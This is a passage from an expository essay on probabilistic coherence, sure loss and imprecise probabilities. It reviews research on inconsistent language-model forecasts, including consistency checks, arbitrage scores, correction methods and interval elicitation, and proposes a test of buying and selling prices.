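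This is a better argument for coherence than any that relies on exploiters, but it applies only where a system often misses gains that its rivals take. Competition rewards good results, which a system can get without coherent prices. The reasoner that buys a ticket on *a* and then declines the other tickets misses no sure gain, although its prices remain incoherent. For the same reason, competition does not favour exact probabilities over a credal set if the system plans ahead.

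A second reply is that exploiters will improve. An AI exploiter with a copy of another system's code could privately test millions of offers on it before trading, which would make it much more likely to find a sure loss if one exists. Bales mentions access to source code as one way exploiting AI might differ from exploiting people. But if a system's prices avoid sure loss, no exploiter can use them to force one, however capable it is. Better exploiters may also know more about the world, which gives a system reason to widen the gap between its buying and selling prices. If two in five of the customers in the rain example knew the weather in advance, the break-even prices would move from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.7.

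The strongest reply in defense of coherence is that a strong reasoner can achieve it with very little effort. A linear program can calculate the natural extension of a short list of prices, and a system that adopts it does not have to withdraw any purchase it has agreed to make. A system that can prove difficult theorems is unlikely to overlook that two tickets together pay the same as a third. This argument assumes only that the system looks for the consequences of its commitments and acts on what it finds, so it applies even without an exploiter or a competitor.

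The computation required rises quickly with the number of questions, and a system that groups outcomes to simplify the problem loses detail. Bales also reports a suggestion that intelligence makes consistency harder. Many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility, perhaps because finer distinctions between outcomes create more opportunities for conflict. He does not consider this decisive, and the comparison is weak evidence about a system that can check its own prices by computer.

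However, easy calculation does not guarantee exact probabilities, because the natural extension may still leave a wide gap between buying and selling prices. The system would need further evidence or an arbitrary choice to close the gap, and more computing power provides neither if the system has already drawn every consequence of its evidence.

Some defenders argue instead that complete preferences are the simpler design, because anyone who can build an agent with incomplete preferences and a special rule for avoiding dominated plans could build a similarly capable agent with complete preferences and without the rule. That may well be true, but it is an argument about what is easy to build. A designer who wants a system to have no preference about its own shutdown may decide the rule is worth the extra work.

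## Inconsistent forecasts by language models

Current language models often state inconsistent probabilities. People use these models to forecast elections, prices and other events, usually asking each question in a separate session. Researchers test the answers by treating them as betting prices and calculating how much an opponent could win. The test requires only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the questions, so they can run it before the outcomes are known.

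### Ten checks and an arbitrage score

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built groups of related questions from prediction markets and news articles. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. The table lists their ten checks, where F is the model's forecast, and shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed each one.

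| Check | Requirement | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 27% | 18% |
| And | F(P and Q) is at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) | 24% | 23% |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q) and at most their sum | 48% | 48% |
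| And–or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 65% | 57% |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 47% | 45% |

Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a failure by treating the forecasts as the opening prices of an automated market. A trader who moves the price of a ticket from a to p gains ln(p/a) if the event occurs and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it does not. The arbitrage score is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee.

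Suppose a model gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. The trader moves both prices to 0.5. If it rains, the profit is

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041.

If it stays dry, the two terms swap places and the profit is the same. Any other pair of new prices would lower the sum of the profits in the two cases, so at least one of them would fall below 0.041, which is therefore the score. For forecasts a and b of an event and its negation, the general formula is

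−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, which should sum to 1, score 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss that sum by 0.1 but score 0.057, because the logarithms in the score give more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

More consistent models also tended to forecast better. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The average arbitrage score had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. Among the individual checks, the conditional check had the strongest correlation on market questions, at 0.92, and the double conditional check had the strongest on news questions, at 0.75. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on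 market questions but −0.36 on news questions. Some of the link between consistency and accuracy reflects general ability, since more capable models tend to do better on both. But error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated less strongly with the Brier score, at 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions.

### Newer models

Later models still fail such checks, though how often they fail depends heavily on how people ask the questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) repeated the ten checks on a small model before and after training it to forecast. Training lowered the arbitrage score by 15 per cent overall and by 75 per cent on the "and" check, but the model did worse on the negation check.

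Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, replaced the list of separate checks with a linear program that searches every combination of bets on a fixed set of events. They gave 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. They asked each of the 14 resulting questions in a separate session.

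On average, an opponent could guarantee a profit of 0.2 per cent of the total stake against GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 19.9 per cent against Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were less consistent when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Some irrelevant remarks, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", also made them less consistent, and the worst of these remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Averaging five answers helped little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95 per cent of cases. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared.

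Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast on questions about politics, technology and other events. When three models answered related questions in separate conversations, their failure rates exceeded 50 per cent for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. A model that answers in separate conversations has no record of its earlier prices, so it cannot turn down a bet that would complete a sure loss. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from this missing record rather than an inability to apply the rules of probability.

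A low score can also come from uninformative answers. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, which has had no outside peer review, Dragonevskiy (2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters scored close to zero on many checks partly because it was almost certain of everything. Its answers to the same question in Russian and English were much less consistent.

### Does correcting the forecasts help?

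Paleka and colleagues tried to repair a model's forecasts with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it generates a related one, gets the model's forecasts for both, and replaces them with the consistent pair that a trader would choose. The corrected forecasts did better on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably better on other checks or in accuracy.

A theorem that Dragonevskiy extends from earlier work states that moving a set of inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent set lowers their total squared error whatever happens. In the rain example, moving both forecasts from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the total from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not it rains. But if it rains, the squared error on the rain question alone rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The guarantee applies to the total error, but a user may care about only one question.

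Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got better results by using the reasons behind the forecasts. They collected forecasts and written reasoning on groups of related questions from GPT-5.1, which could search the news, then trained a smaller model to read each group together and revise the forecasts. On questions published after the smaller model's release, this improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent and reduced violations by 82 to 90 per cent.

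Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 per cent. An untrained language model also produced fully consistent forecasts, but they were 4 per cent less accurate than the originals. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the written reasoning from their method, its improvement fell to 2.7 per cent. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from weighing the evidence again rather than from consistency.

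Training for consistency alone can also make forecasts less accurate. Dragonevskiy penalised a small model for every guaranteed profit an opponent could make. In two of four runs, the model became consistent by becoming less accurate. A model can do this by answering 0.5 to every question, which passes the negation check perfectly. Adding a penalty for inaccurate forecasts prevented most of these failures.

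### One number, three readings

These studies take one number per question from the model and assume that it would both buy and sell at that price. Filbry and colleagues state this explicitly. Under this assumption, avoiding sure loss and coherence are equivalent, so every inconsistency a test finds counts as a sure loss.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The table shows how the assessment of these three probabilities depends on the trades the model would accept.

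| The numbers are | Trades the model accepts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fair prices | Buying and selling | Sure loss |
| Buying prices | Buying only | Coherent |
| Selling prices | Selling only | Avoids sure loss but incoherent |

If the model's numbers are fair prices, an opponent can buy the two separate tickets from it for a total of 0.7833 and sell it the joint ticket for 0.8167, for a certain profit of 0.0334. If they are only buying prices, the model does not offer to sell the separate tickets, and coherence allows the buying price of a package to exceed the sum of the buying prices of its parts. If they are only selling prices, the model's offer to sell the separate tickets for 0.7833 commits it to selling the joint ticket at any price above that. Its stated price of 0.8167 is therefore too high, but no opponent can use the mistake to force a loss.

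The same problem affects Paleka and colleagues' checks. If we treat the forecasts as buying prices, eight of the ten checks can never reveal a sure loss, because in some outcome every ticket in the group either pays or lapses. For example, tickets on P, on Q, on "P and Q" and on "P or Q" all pay if both events occur. Only the negation and "but" checks include tickets that cannot both pay. Forecasts for an event and its negation that add up to less than 1 fail the negation check but are coherent as buying prices.

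The reported failure rates therefore measure how often a model's forecasts cannot serve as fair prices, not how often a model that was free to decline bets would face a sure loss.

Andrews and Sarkar's measure shows how large a gap between buying and selling prices would protect a model from sure loss. They prove that the guaranteed profit per unit of stake equals the smallest d for which some probability lies within d of every forecast. If the model bought at d below each forecast and sold at d above it, that probability would lie between its buying and selling prices for every forecast, so the model would avoid sure loss. On average, GPT-OSS-120B would need a margin of 0.2 percentage points on each side, and Mistral Small 3.2 about 20 points.

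### Studies that ask for intervals

In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask models for a lower and an upper probability for each possible answer to a question, to separate ambiguity in the question from the model's lack of knowledge. In one experiment, models had to work out a rule for transforming words, and the researchers added noise by randomly changing capital letters to lower case. Uncertainty scores based on single numbers rose with the noise, while scores based on intervals stayed flat, as intended.

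The method enforces part of the weaker standard instead of testing it, because a program repeats the request until the lower probabilities add up to at most 1. When exactly one answer can be correct, this rules out a sure loss from buying a ticket on every answer. But the program does not compare each bound with what the other bounds imply. Miranda's prices for the winner of a tennis tournament would pass, even though three of the selling prices were too high.

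The requirement is too strict when several answers can be correct. Yang and colleagues give the example of which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, where both "England" and "Wales" are correct. A model could therefore coherently pay almost 1 for a ticket on each answer.

Yang and colleagues also describe a prompt that asks for the most the model would pay for a bet on each answer. The prompt requires these prices to add up to exactly 1, which leaves no gap between buying and selling prices when the answers exclude each other. In another method, they collect single probabilities from several models or several runs and take the lowest and highest for each answer. If the numbers from each model or run form a probability distribution, the resulting intervals are coherent by construction, so checking them cannot reveal a failure.

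*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) measured how much a language model would pay for data and how much it would accept to sell it. But the model played a company's buyer in one task and a hospital's decision-maker in the other, so the results are not one reasoner's buying and selling prices. Dragonevskiy restates Walley's conditions for probability intervals and lists their use in language models as future work.

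None of these studies tests whether a model's prices can avoid sure loss and still be incoherent.

### How to test the gap

Such a test needs a buying price and a selling price for each of several related tickets. A researcher could ask for the highest price at which the model would buy each ticket and the lowest at which it would sell, and tell the model it may decline any offer in between. The researcher could then make offers at various prices to see whether the model's choices match its answers.

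If the questions cover only an event and its negation, buying prices that avoid sure loss are also coherent, provided that each lies between 0 and 1. To test coherence separately, the questions need to include events that imply or overlap one another, like the 14 events in the stock example.

Suppose a model's lower and upper prices for each of the three stock tickets are 0.02 below and 0.02 above the earlier forecast. Probabilities of 0.41 for a small fall and 0.40 for a small rise fit all these prices, so the credal set is not empty and the model avoids sure loss. The next step is to compare each price with its natural extension, which a linear program can calculate.

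| Ticket | Stated buying and selling prices | Natural extension |
|---|---|---|
| Small fall | 0.3800 and 0.4200 | 0.3934 and 0.4200 |
| Small rise | 0.3633 and 0.4033 | 0.3767 and 0.4033 |
| Either | 0.7967 and 0.8367 | 0.7967 and 0.8233 |

Three of the six prices change, so the model is incoherent. For instance, buying "either" at 0.7967 and selling "small rise" at 0.4033 has the same result as buying "small fall" at 0.3934, but the model's stated limit for buying that ticket is 0.3800.

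The result depends on the margin on each side. Below about 0.011, the model faces a sure loss. Between about 0.011 and 0.033 it avoids sure loss but is incoherent, and from about 0.033 upwards it is coherent. A model could therefore pass both tests by giving wide intervals, and one that answered "between 0 and 1" to every uncertain question would always pass. To detect this, the researcher should report the widths and include questions with known chances, such as the roll of a fair die. Even then, a wide interval may reflect caution about better-informed traders instead of imprecise beliefs.

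Repeating each question would show how much the prices vary by chance, and asking the questions both separately and together would show how much they depend on the model having access to its earlier answers. The researcher could then show the model the price implied by its other commitments. If the model adopts that price, the mismatch was probably an oversight. If it keeps the old one, the researcher could offer the underlying trades as a single contract. A model that accepts each trade but refuses the contract is rejecting the package principle, so the mismatch is more than an oversight.
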